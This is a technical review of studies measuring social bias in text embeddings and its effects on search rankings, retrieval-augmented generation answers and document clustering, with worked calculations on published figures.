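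With the original biographies, the classifiers were right 96.9% to 99.5% of the time. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, their accuracy ranged from 74.5% for fastText to 80.2% for text-embedding-3-large, compared with 50% for guessing. Other words in the biographies evidently still indicate gender.

Even when gender can be recovered, a ranking doesn't necessarily use it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also trained a model to score applicants, using hiring scores that were deliberately biased by gender. They then took the 100 best applicants by unbiased scores and checked what share of the men and of the women among them reached the model's top 100. With GloVe and the original biographies, 98% of the men did but only 35% of the women. With the edited biographies, the figures were 82% and 61%.

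Their results allow a rough check of whether a property of the vectors predicts the ranking. Across the nine models, the classifiers' accuracy at recovering gender has a rank correlation of about −0.3 with the gap between men and women in the top 100, for both versions of the biographies. A correlation at this sample size has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so this is no evidence of a relationship in either direction. The scoring model also adds a trained step, with different settings for each embedder, that simple vector search doesn't have.

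### Police reports with a racial label

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) tested explicit racial labels instead of names. A language model wrote 50 short police reports: 20 about violent crime, 20 about property crime and 10 neutral ones, such as a report of a witness coming forward. Each report had five versions. Four described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth gave no race. Dutta ranked the reports with six embedders for 20 search queries, such as "Who assaulted someone?"

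Across the six embedders, adding "White" did not significantly change average similarity, while adding "Asian" or "Hispanic" lowered it in all three kinds of report. "Black" lowered it significantly in reports of violent and property crime. Because "White" had no significant effect, the extra word alone probably doesn't explain the drop for the other labels. Dutta suggests that the embedders may treat white as the default identity.

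The standardized effects are all below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. The largest was 0.068, for "Asian" in reports of property crime. But standardizing makes it hard to see how consistent the effects are, because it appears to divide them by the overall spread of similarities, which includes differences between the embedders, queries and incidents.

A paired comparison removes those differences. For "Asian" in reports of violent crime, the standardized effect is 0.029 and the paired test statistic is 11.04, from 960 pairs. Dividing the statistic by √960 gives the average change relative to how much the change varies from pair to pair:

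11.04 ÷ √960 ≈ 0.36

The same change in similarity thus looks negligible or moderate depending on the denominator. Neither figure shows how many places a report moves.

### The smallest gap and the largest displacement

Dutta reports a similarity gap and a rank displacement for each embedder. The similarity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average similarity among the five versions. The rank displacement is the average number of places between a report with a racial label and the same report without one. The table gives the averages for violent and property crime, along with each embedder's position on each measure, where 1 is the smallest.

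| Embedder | Gap position | Similarity gap | Displacement position | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 1 | 0.0043 | 6 | 7.44 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 2 | 0.0063 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 3 | 0.0064 | 4 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 | 4 | 0.0180 | 2 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 5 | 0.0193 | 3 | 6.24 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | 6 | 0.0194 | 5 | 7.18 |

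Dutta doesn't calculate the correlation between the two measures, but the table contains what is needed for Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. The differences between the two positions are −5, 1, −1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 36. With six embedders:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 36) ÷ [6 × (6² − 1)] = 1 − 216 ÷ 210 ≈ −0.03

In this small sample, the size of the similarity gap barely predicts how far the reports move. The embedder with the smallest gap, ada-002, has the largest displacement. An agency that switched from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to ada-002 to reduce bias would cut the gap by 78% but increase the average displacement from 6.24 places to 7.44.

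One likely reason is that ada-002 gives the reports very similar scores, so a tiny change moves a report past many others. Averaging may also contribute. If a label raises similarity by 0.01 in half the reports and lowers it by 0.01 in the other half, the changes cancel in the gap but add up in the displacement.

Six embedders are far too few to settle the question, since a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The result also depends heavily on ada-002, without which the correlation among the other five is 0.7. The data therefore show that a small gap can occur with a large displacement, but not that the two are generally unrelated.

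Dutta's ranking method also inflates the displacement. All five versions of each report appear in the same list, so a query about violent crime ranks 100 texts describing only 20 incidents. If the five versions of an incident occupy adjacent places in random order, the version with no label will be two places away from the others on average, however small the differences in similarity. The 1.82 for text-embedding-3-small is close to that figure and may reflect little more than the embedder placing versions of the same incident together. A real database would normally have one version of each report. Ranking each version separately against the same set of other documents, as Jouanneau and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

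Displacement also doesn't capture direction, so it can't show which groups' reports moved up. Even if it could, a higher rank isn't clearly an advantage in a search for suspects. Dutta worries that investigators will see white suspects too often and miss others, but being overlooked in such a search could also protect an innocent person. The reports and queries are synthetic, and a real system might reorder the results before an investigator sees them.

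### Would an association score have predicted the rankings?

None of these studies tested whether a WEAT or SEAT score predicts the rankings. Yadav's audit of recruitment embedders measured bias in the vectors but, as Yadav acknowledges, did not measure any ranking outcome. Uriot measured both, but ran the retrieval test on only one embedder. No published study appears to have scored a range of search embedders with WEAT or SEAT and compared the scores with non-uniformity, exclusion or displacement.

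The closest test used static embeddings. In *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) ranked news articles with several search algorithms. One averaged the static vectors of the words in each query and document, then ranked documents by cosine similarity. They measured whether queries with stereotypically female or male words brought up documents with similarly gendered language. Gender bias remained in the rankings after they removed the main gender direction from the word vectors.

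That result is a reason not to rely on one direction in the vectors, but it doesn't test WEAT. Fabris and colleagues also used word vectors to decide how gendered the queries and documents were, so their measure of bias in the rankings shares some assumptions with the embeddings under test.

Chuthamsatid and colleagues found that Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 placed 81% of technology words closer to male words than to female ones. But in the separate study that ranked synthetic résumés, most of them technology-related, the same embedder put white women first more often than any other group. The word test would have suggested a male group instead, though the comparison is loose because that test used words such as "he" and "she" while the résumé rankings used names.

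Dutta's results don't follow a simple stereotype either. Adding "Black" to a report slightly lowered its similarity to queries about violent crime. If the embedders linked Black people with violence, the similarity should have risen.

Wilson and Caliskan found that the embedders' preferences didn't follow the make-up of the workforce, a pattern that WEAT could miss entirely. GritLM, for example, preferred women's names for an engineering category in which only 15.4% of workers are women. They interpret the overall results as a preference for white and male names, regardless of the job.

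Suppose white names are 0.005 closer than Black names to every job description, for both engineers and teachers. A WEAT with engineering and teaching as its attribute sets would subtract each name's similarity to one set from its similarity to the other, so the 0.005 would cancel and the effect size would be zero. In a search for either job, the same résumé would still rank higher with a white name than with a Black name.

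## Retrieval-augmented generation: from the embedder's bias to the answer's bias

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that an embedder has fetched. Unlike a recruiter searching résumés, who sees the ranking, the user may see only the answer. A skewed ranking then matters only to the extent that it skews the answer. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing an embedder's bias in small steps and recording what happened to the answers.

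### Counting documents instead of measuring associations

Kim and colleagues didn't use an association test. They wrote questions that have both male and female answers, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and looked at the document that the embedder ranked first for each one. The embedder's bias is:

b = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ [ b₁(s) − b₂(s) ]

S is the set of top documents, one per question. b₁(s) is 1 if document s gives information about a woman and 0 otherwise, and b₂(s) does the same for men. For political questions, b₁ marks conservative views and b₂ liberal ones. If 30 of 100 top documents are only about women, 55 are only about men, and the other 15 are about both or neither, b is (30 − 55)/100 = −0.25. GTE-base, the embedder in the main experiments, scored −0.25 on gender and −0.43 on politics.

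The same formula gives the bias of the answers, with or without retrieval. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled the documents and the names in the answers. In a check on political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time. The annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so political labels from either source are noisy.

This measure and an association test can disagree completely. Suppose half the questions are about physics and half about dance, and an embedder returns a man for every physics question and a woman for every dance question. Then b is zero even though every result follows the stereotype, and a WEAT with physics and dance words might well detect the bias. An embedder that returned men for 90% of the questions in every subject would have a b of −0.8, but WEAT could miss this, as it could miss a preference for white names that is the same for every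 job.

The score also depends on the document collection. If most of the documents about athletes are about men, even an embedder that ignored gender would usually return a document about a man. Kim and colleagues treat the effects of the embedder and the collection on this score as inseparable.

### Two hundred and forty RAG systems

Kim and colleagues proposed a simple equation for the bias of the whole system:

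R = s × E + L + ε

R is the bias of the RAG answers, E is the embedder's bias, and L is the language model's bias when it answers without documents. The sensitivity s is the share of a change in the embedder's bias that carries over to the answers. The noise term ε covers everything else, such as how relevant the documents are.

To test the equation, they needed embedders with different levels of bias. They fine-tuned GTE-base contrastively to rank documents about women above documents about men, or documents with conservative views above documents with liberal views. By varying the length of training, the number of layers trained and how far they blended the new weights with the old, they made 60 embedders for gender and 60 for politics. They picked 20 of each, spread evenly across the range of bias, and paired every one with six language models to make 240 RAG systems. Each system fetched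 one document per question, and the test sets had 145 questions on gender and 200 on politics.

For all six language models, the bias of the answers rose roughly linearly with the bias of the embedder. In one example, Llama 405B was asked who led a movement for civil rights. Its answer was Martin Luther King Jr. when the original embedder retrieved a text about him, and Rosa Parks when a fine-tuned embedder retrieved one about her.

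### Estimating the sensitivity

Negative scores in the table mean a lean toward men or liberal views. The fifth column gives the embedder bias at which the answers would be balanced.

| Bias | Language model | Model alone | With original embedder | Embedder bias for balanced answers | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| | Llama 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
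| | Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| | Gemma 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| | Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| | Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| Politics | Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| | Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| | Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| | Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| | Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
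| | Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Kim and colleagues plot the lines without listing their slopes, so the last column is an estimate from two points on each line: the original embedder and the point where the answers balance. For Llama 8B on gender, that gives:

s ≈ [0 − (−0.62)] ÷ [0.38 − (−0.25)] = 0.62 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.98

A two-point estimate assumes that the original embedder lies exactly on the line, so small differences between the models mean little, and the values above 1 may be error. But the estimate is good enough for a rough prediction. An embedder with a bias of 0.10, slightly toward women, should give Llama 8B's answers a bias of 0.98 × (0.10 − 0.38), or about −0.27. A neutral embedder should give −0.37, which is about 69% men and 31% women if every answer names one person. For balanced answers, the embedder needs a bias of 0.38 toward women.

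The noise term, ε, is large. On politics, Llama 8B's line gives a bias of −0.24 when the embedder is neutral, while the model alone scores −0.85, so ε is about 0.61. Without ε, the equation would predict a bias of 0.60 × (−0.43) − 0.85 = −1.11 with the original embedder, which is outside the possible range. In this case ε is more like a fixed offset than random noise, and finding its size requires running the system.

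Kim and colleagues conclude that the language models are highly sensitive to the embedder on gender and less sensitive on politics, where the models also differ more from one another. They suggest that developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not to balance the names of public figures. The tasks probably contribute too, because a text about Rosa Parks contains an answer to a question that asks for a name, whereas a political text only argues for one of two options. When a fine-tuned embedder retrieved a Republican text on energy, Llama 8B chose the free-market option, but Gemma 9B chose government investment in renewables.

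Low sensitivity can make it impossible for any embedder to balance a system's answers. If a system has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a bias of −0.4 with a neutral embedder, the embedder would need a bias of 1.33 to compensate, but the maximum is 1. Kim and colleagues found such a case in Qwen 2 7B on politics.

### One embedder, many answers

With the original embedder, the bias of the political answers ranged from −0.02 for Gemma 27B to −0.52 for Mistral. The embedder's vectors were the same in all six systems, so any WEAT or SEAT score would have been the same too. Even with a perfect measure of the embedder, a developer would also need to know the document collection and the language model's own lean and sensitivity to predict which of these results to expect.

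Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of the document collection by varying its contents while keeping the embedder and Llama 405B fixed. They built a small collection with 176 documents about men and 176 about women, and another with equal numbers of liberal and conservative documents, then changed the proportions. The answers' bias changed linearly with the collection's bias, both with the original embedder and with one that produced balanced answers on the evenly split collection. Small changes in the proportions barely affected that balance. With an embedder that had been fine-tuned much further, the relationship was no longer linear.

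They recommend deliberately biasing the embedder in the opposite direction to the rest of the system. By their measure this works, even when an embedder with 109 million parameters has to offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion. But the correction fits only one language model. If a developer chooses the embedder that balances Mistral's political answers, with a bias of 0.53, and later replaces Mistral with Llama 405B, the estimated line predicts a bias of 1.00 × (0.53 − 0.04) = 0.49. The answers would then lean about as far toward conservative views as they leaned toward liberal ones with the original embedder.

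The correction can also reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues scored the relevance of each embedder's top result on a set of standard search tasks, where 1 is the best possible score. The original embedder scored 0.526, and the ones that balanced gender scored between 0.519 and 0.528. The one that balanced Llama 8B's political answers scored 0.481, about 9% below the original. Kim and colleagues call the losses minimal, which describes the gender results better than the political one.

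Another of their experiments comes closer to an association test. They enlarged the part of each query's vector that points in the same direction as the embedder's vector for the word "female". This brought back more documents about women, and the answers shifted the same way. A single word's vector can therefore steer retrieval, as association tests assume. But the search results became much less relevant, scoring 0.419 in the balanced systems for five of the six language models. The experiment also doesn't show that a WEAT score predicts how biased an unmodified embedder is.

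Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to choose the right embedder before a system is in use. To choose one, a developer would need test questions like the real ones, similar documents, and a language model with the same sensitivity. A developer who had all of these could measure the answers directly.

### Why the line is straight

In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues found the same kind of linear relationship without altering the embedder. For each of 200 political questions, their system finds the most relevant liberal document and the most relevant conservative one, then picks the conservative one with probability m and the liberal one otherwise. The expected bias of the retrieved documents is therefore 2m − 1. They varied m with four language models, and the relationship was linear in each. They conclude that the bias comes from the documents in the language model's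 input and not directly from the embedder.

That conclusion is sound, but the straight line is less of a discovery here than it was for Kim and colleagues. Suppose the answers have a bias of A when every document is conservative and B when every document is liberal. With a random mixture, the average has to be:

R = m × A + (1 − m) × B = [(A − B) ÷ 2] × E + (A + B) ÷ 2

This is a straight line whatever A and B are. The sensitivity is half the difference between the two extremes, and the bias with a neutral retriever is their average. The language model's bias without documents isn't in the equation, which may be why Kim and colleagues needed such a large ε to connect it to the line. Their own result was not guaranteed in this way, because fine-tuning an embedder also changes which documents about women or men it returns.

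Nor is a straight line guaranteed when the language model reads several documents, since one can change the effect of another. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with two, three and five documents, giving each position its own weight:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + ε

They fitted the weights on four fifths of the combinations they had tried and predicted the answers' bias for the rest. On politics, the predictions explained 90% to 99% of the variation. On gender, the figure was about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma with five. Gemma often refused to answer those questions, which may partly explain the lower figure.

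The weights show that a document's position matters even when it stays within the top k. Llama gave more weight to early documents for both kinds of bias, while Qwen gave more weight to later ones for gender bias. If changing a name moves a document from first place to third, Llama's answer could therefore change, even though a measure of exclusion from the top five would stay the same. Adding documents reduced each one's influence.

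### Retrieval that lowers measured bias

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, asked instead whether adding retrieval to a language model makes it more or less biased. The earlier studies they review mostly found harm. Biases in the retrieved documents often carried over into the answers and sometimes grew, and fairness could get worse even after researchers removed biased content from the collection. Parihar and Cheng object that some of these studies used documents only a sentence or two long.

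They used much longer texts. Their system fetched the five closest 250-word passages from either Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) or a large web crawl (C4) and gave them to Llama 3 8B. They kept the same embedder throughout. The first two rows below combine three stereotype tests (StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias). Higher scores mean more bias, but the scales differ between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No retrieval | With Wikipedia | With web pages |
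|---|---|---|---|
| Combined stereotype tests | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |
| BOLD (open-ended text) | 6.32 | 5.31 | 4.78 |
| HolisticBias | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, retrieval lowered the score for nine of the ten kinds of bias in the combined tests. The exception was socioeconomic bias, which rose from 2.07 to 2.58 with Wikipedia and 2.48 with web pages. Parihar and Cheng think that varied outside text counteracts the model's stereotypes. Adding any text might instead weaken all the model's preferences, stereotyped or not. Fetching random passages of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

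In the second row, step-by-step reasoning alone barely changed the bias score, from 2.72 to 2.77, but adding retrieval then raised it to 3.41 or 3.53. When the model reasoned first, retrieval increased bias in seven of the ten categories with either collection. These results don't fit the study's conclusion that reasoning increases bias while the benefits of retrieval persist. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable, but the overall increase from retrieval is larger than the reduction behind the study's main result.

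Parihar and Cheng also found that answers with more male-oriented language had higher bias scores, with correlations of 0.70 for Wikipedia and 0.66 for web pages. They suggest retrieving more documents about women, which is similar to using the reverse-biased embedder. But a correlation can't show that this would lower the bias scores, and Kim and colleagues measured the balance of names rather than stereotypes.

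### How the findings fit together

The linear equation leaves room for retrieval to help or to harm. Subtracting the language model's own bias from both sides gives the change that retrieval makes:

R − L = s × E + ε

Bias falls if this change pushes against the language model's own lean without overshooting, and rises if it pushes in the same direction. The 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues includes both cases, with the same embedder and language models. For politics, they used equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. For gender, they used Wikipedia biographies, mostly of men, and asked the model to choose between a man and a woman in the same occupation, such as the philosophers Plato and Susanne Langer.

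| | Politics | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | 0 | −0.491 |
| Top retrieved documents | −0.12 | −0.8 |
| Llama alone | −0.72 | −0.073 |
| Llama with one document | −0.30 | −0.8 |
| Llama with five documents | −0.25 | −0.664 |
| Qwen alone | −0.80 | −0.255 |
| Qwen with one document | −0.32 | −0.791 |
| Qwen with five documents | −0.42 | −0.482 |

The political documents were more balanced than the language models, and retrieval cut Llama's political bias by more than half. On gender, Llama was almost balanced, but the documents leaned much further toward men, and retrieval made its answers heavily biased. Parihar and Cheng's general-purpose text may have had the same effect as the balanced political statements, though they didn't measure the bias of the text their system retrieved.

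The answers' bias doesn't always fall between the model's and the documents'. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Llama 8B alone scored −0.52 on gender and the retrieved documents scored −0.25, but the answers scored −0.62. This may be because a document about both a man and a woman counts as neutral, but the language model still has to pick one.

Refusals can also reverse the apparent effect of retrieval. *ReFaRAG* counts each refusal as zero when it measures political bias. Without documents, Gemma refused 85.5% of the 200 questions and scored −0.145, which means that all 29 of its answers were liberal. When Zhao and colleagues added documents, it refused 8% and scored −0.20, which corresponds to about 112 liberal answers and 72 conservative ones. The measured bias grew even though the liberal share of Gemma's answers fell from 100% to 61%.

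## Clustering: groups that form along source, language or gender

People usually treat the clusters in a collection as its themes. An analyst with 10,000 replies to a public consultation may read 20 from each cluster and report what each one is about. If the clusters follow who wrote the replies or where they were published, the report will describe themes that don't exist. An association score is a poor predictor of whether clusters will form this way.

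### An example with two coordinates

Suppose each document's vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for documents about health and −1 for documents about transport. The second is 1.2 if the author is a woman and −1.2 if the author is a man. The four combinations are equally common.

An association test could use the women's and men's documents as its target sets. Its attribute sets could be texts about health, at (1, 0), and texts about transport, at (−1, 0). Every health document then has an association of 1.28 and every transport document −1.28, whoever wrote it. Women and men each write about the two topics equally often, so the average association is zero for both groups, and the effect size d is also zero.

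K-means with two clusters nevertheless separates the women's documents from the men's. That split puts the centres at (0, 1.2) and (0, −1.2), and each document is 1 away from its centre, so the squared error is 1 per document. Splitting by topic puts the centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the squared error is 1.2², or 1.44, per document. K-means can get stuck on the topic split if it starts there, but a program that tries several starting points and keeps the result with the lowest error will choose the gender split.

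Suppose 55% of women's documents and 45% of men's are about health. This creates a small association but doesn't change the clusters. In the last row of the table, the association is the same, but the groups are closer together.

| Gender coordinate | Women's / men's documents about health | d | Error, split by gender | Error, split by topic | Best two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.2 | 50% / 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.44 | Women and men |
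| ±1.2 | 55% / 45% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.43 | Women and men |
| ±0.8 | 55% / 45% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.63 | Health and transport |

The last two rows have the same d, but each cluster contains a single gender in one row and a 55–45 mix in the other. Here d depends on how each group's documents divide between the topics. The clusters depend on whether the groups lie further apart than the topics do, which d doesn't measure. Using more clusters doesn't mix the groups, because with four clusters each combination of topic and gender gets its own.

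### Names and words in static embeddings

The early evidence comes from static embeddings. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, used k-means to sort thousands of American first names into 12 clusters by their word2vec vectors. The algorithm had no demographic information. They then looked up who has the names, and six of the clusters show how strongly the groups separated:

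| Examples from the cluster | Female | Average birth year | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda, Renee | 98% | 1983 | 4% | 4% | 89% |
| Janice, Jeanette | 98% | 1968 | 8% | 4% | 84% |
| Marquisha, Latisha | 89% | 1978 | 48% | 3% | 47% |
| Miguel, Violeta | 56% | 1986 | 2% | 70% | 21% |
| Dashaun, Jamell | 5% | 1984 | 32% | 5% | 59% |
| Keith, Alfred | 4% | 1976 | 6% | 3% | 86% |

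The first two clusters are equally female and differ mainly in age. No cluster of first names was mostly Asian American, but clustering surnames produced one that was, so the groups depend on the input.

Swinger and colleagues used these clusters to generate association tests automatically and found 235 significant links between names and words in word2vec. They also tried a version of word2vec that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. The names still clustered strongly by gender, but the most gendered clusters produced far fewer significant associations. This result is a reason not to treat a finding of little or no bias as clearance for clustering, although Swinger and colleagues suggest that such a finding could be a "green light" for using an embedding.

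In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured the same effect on ordinary words. They tested two debiasing methods. One removes each neutral word's component along a gender direction, and the other trains GloVe to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can drop. Both methods greatly reduce bias as their developers defined it, by a word's position on the line between "he" and "she".

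Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, ranked by their positions before debiasing, and split them into two clusters. They left out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. Guessing would match about half of the words to the right gender.

| Embedding | Match before debiasing | Match after debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, gender direction removed | 99.9% | 92.5% |
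| GloVe, gender coordinate dropped | 100% | 85.6% |

"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) explains that debiasing changes a word's position relative to "he" and "she" but barely changes its similarity to most other words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so K-means can still group these words together.

This doesn't show that WEAT would have missed the clusters. The debiased vectors passed a test based on one direction, but all three WEATs that Gonen and Goldberg ran with men's and women's names were still significant for both embeddings. The 1,000 words are also extreme cases. For word2vec, they include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other, so some of the match probably reflects topics such as childcare and sport.

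A later debiasing method broke up the gender clusters. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) lists two clusters of 36 professions each, with 20 stereotypically male professions in one and 17 in the other. That is close to an even mix, but the clusters don't group similar jobs together very well, since "surgeon" is in one and "neurosurgeon" is in the other.

Lists of names are also easier to cluster by group than whole documents are, because a name alone contains little else to sort by, while documents can also be sorted by topic.

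### Political texts that cluster by source

The best evidence for sentence embeddings concerns where a text was published. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, combined 3,211 newspaper articles, summaries of bills in the US Congress and presidential executive orders. Experts had assigned each text to one of 21 policy areas, such as education. Fan and colleagues embedded the texts with ten models and ran k-means with 21 clusters to try to recover those areas.

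They labeled each cluster with its most common policy area and scored the clusters by purity, the share of all documents whose own area matches their cluster's label. They then removed source information from the vectors and clustered again.

| Embedder | Purity before | Purity after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.269 | 0.411 |
| GIST-small | 0.330 | 0.483 |
| E5-small | 0.237 | 0.356 |
| MPNet | 0.334 | 0.481 |
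| GIST-base | 0.320 | 0.470 |
| E5-base | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.249 | 0.411 |
| MXB-large | 0.299 | 0.410 |
| GIST-large | 0.294 | 0.434 |
| E5-large | 0.211 | 0.297 |

Every embedder improved, so documents on the same subject had been split into different clusters by source. But even in the best result, more than half of the documents were in a cluster labelled with another policy area. The benefit also depends on which sources are used. With only executive orders and newspapers, E5-small's purity rose only from 0.289 to 0.290.

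Fan and colleagues think contrastive training is partly responsible. Developers often fill each training batch from a single source. If a query and all its candidate passages share a source, whatever the source adds to their vectors raises all the similarities by about the same amount. This barely changes the contrastive loss, so training does little to remove what the source adds.

Language has a similar effect. When a multilingual E5 model embedded German and French summaries of Swiss court rulings, the vectors varied most along a direction that separated the two languages almost perfectly. In searches for the Italian version of a German summary, or the reverse, E5-large ranked the right document first 17.5% of the time. That rose to 82.6% after Fan and colleagues removed the language information.

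### What linear erasure does, and what it can distort

The removal method, LEACE, needs a source label for every document. It replaces each vector x with:

x̃ = μ + P(x − μ), where P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺W

Here μ is the average vector, I is the identity matrix, W is a whitening matrix, and Σ_XC contains the covariances between each dimension and the source labels. The sign ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. The formula whitens the vectors, deletes the directions that vary with the source, and reverses the whitening. With three sources, it deletes at most two directions.

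Afterwards, every source has the same average vector, and no linear classifier can identify the source better than always guessing the most common one. P changes the vectors the least, on average, of all the linear maps that achieve this.

In the two-coordinate example with no association, erasing gender simply deletes the second coordinate, and k-means then splits the documents by topic. The method can distort the topics, though, when group and topic are related. Suppose 80% of women's documents are about health and 80% of men's are about transport. The women's documents then average 0.6 on the topic coordinate and the men's −0.6. Erasure has to make the averages equal, so it moves every woman's document down by 0.6 and every man's up by 0.6:

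| Document | Topic coordinate before | Topic coordinate after |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, health | 1 | 0.4 |
| Man, health | 1 | 1.6 |
| Woman, transport | −1 | −1.6 |
| Man, transport | −1 | −0.4 |

A woman's health document is now 0.8 away from a man's transport document but 1.2 away from a man's health document. K-means with two clusters would still split these documents by topic, but a nearest-neighbour search from a woman's health document could return men's documents about transport before those about health.

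Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can add bias in this way. They checked for damage by applying erasers from their political and legal collections to other tasks, using two embedders. On eight search tasks, no score fell by more than 0.01. This result is reassuring about general use, but the check doesn't test the risk in the example, which arises when source and topic are related in the collection itself. The higher purity on the political texts is better evidence that the benefit outweighed any distortion there.

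### Erasure without labels

Source labels are often missing, and labels for authors' gender or ethnicity are even harder to get. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested ways to do without them. One method clusters the documents with k-means and gives LEACE the cluster labels in place of source labels. Another removes the direction in which the vectors vary most. The most complex method chooses directions for LEACE using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a few components from a large learned set.

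They tested these methods on almost the same political texts, using E5-small. The AUC in the table measures how well a linear classifier could still identify a text's source. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUC for source | Topic purity |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 1.000 | 0.242 |
| Largest direction removed | 0.892 | 0.318 |
| K-means clusters as labels | 0.879 | 0.320 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.713 | 0.263 |
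| True source labels | 0.658 | 0.352 |

The two simple methods achieved about 70% of the improvement that true labels gave, although the source was still easy to identify from the vectors. The sparse autoencoder removed much more information about the source but improved the clusters much less. So even a perfect measure of how much information the vectors contain about a source or social group wouldn't be enough to predict the clusters.

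A comparison of two embedders supports the same point. Kiepura and colleagues clustered summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources without using the source labels. They then measured how well the clusters matched the sources with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

| | E5-small | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for source | 0.999 | 0.986 |
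| Share of source information in the two largest directions | 87% | 27% |
| Match between clusters and sources | 0.74 | 0.08 |

A classifier could identify a text's source almost perfectly from either model's vectors, but only E5-small's clusters formed along source. Source accounts for much of the variation in the directions where E5-small's vectors vary most, like the gender coordinate of ±1.2 in the example, while in MiniLM it mostly affects directions with less variation.

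Using clusters as labels is risky for the same reason. The method assumes that the strongest grouping in the collection is unwanted. When topics are the strongest grouping, as in the last row of the first table, the method would erase them.

Erasure also leaves traces that a linear classifier can't detect. With true labels on the Supreme Court summaries, the linear AUC for E5-small fell to 0.615, but a small neural network still reached 0.880. K-means might pick up some of these traces, because two groups with the same average can still differ in how widely their vectors spread. Kiepura and colleagues tested only source and language, and leave open whether the findings apply to writing style or author identity.

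### How much is known about social groups

No published study appears to have tested whether search embedders cluster documents by the author's gender, ethnicity or dialect when the topic is the same. The closest is *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for embeddings of writing style. Some of its datasets are labelled by the author's gender, age, ethnicity, education or native language, and others by dialect. Its clustering tasks use k-means to form as many clusters as there are labels. They then use V-measure to score how well the clusters match the labels, from 0 (no relationship) to 100 (a perfect match).

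General-purpose embedders averaged between 2.7 (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) and 11.5 (GTE-large) over 53 clustering datasets. The best embedder trained for style, STAR, averaged 25.9. Low scores are desirable for someone who wants clusters by topic, though Rivera Soto and colleagues treat them as a failure to capture style.

An average score in the range of the general-purpose embedders could still go with a noticeable imbalance. If two equal-sized clusters are 70% and 30% women, the V-measure is only about 12, and if they are 60% and 40% women, it is about 3. The averages are also weak evidence about social groups, because 58 of the benchmark's 96 datasets concern authorship and only nine concern demographics. And many of the datasets don't hold the topic fixed, so posts by young authors may cluster together just because they are about school.

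In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared tweets in African American Vernacular English with versions that people had rewritten in standard English. With the embedder EmbeddingGemma, the average cosine similarity was 0.92 between the two versions and 0.41 between unrelated texts. These correspond to squared distances of 0.16 and 1.18, so changing a tweet's dialect moves its embedding much less than changing its content does.

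That makes clusters by dialect less likely but doesn't rule them out. Differences in content are spread over many directions, so if dialect shifts most tweets in the same direction, it could still provide the best single split, especially when the tweets are all about the same topic. Yang didn't run any clustering.

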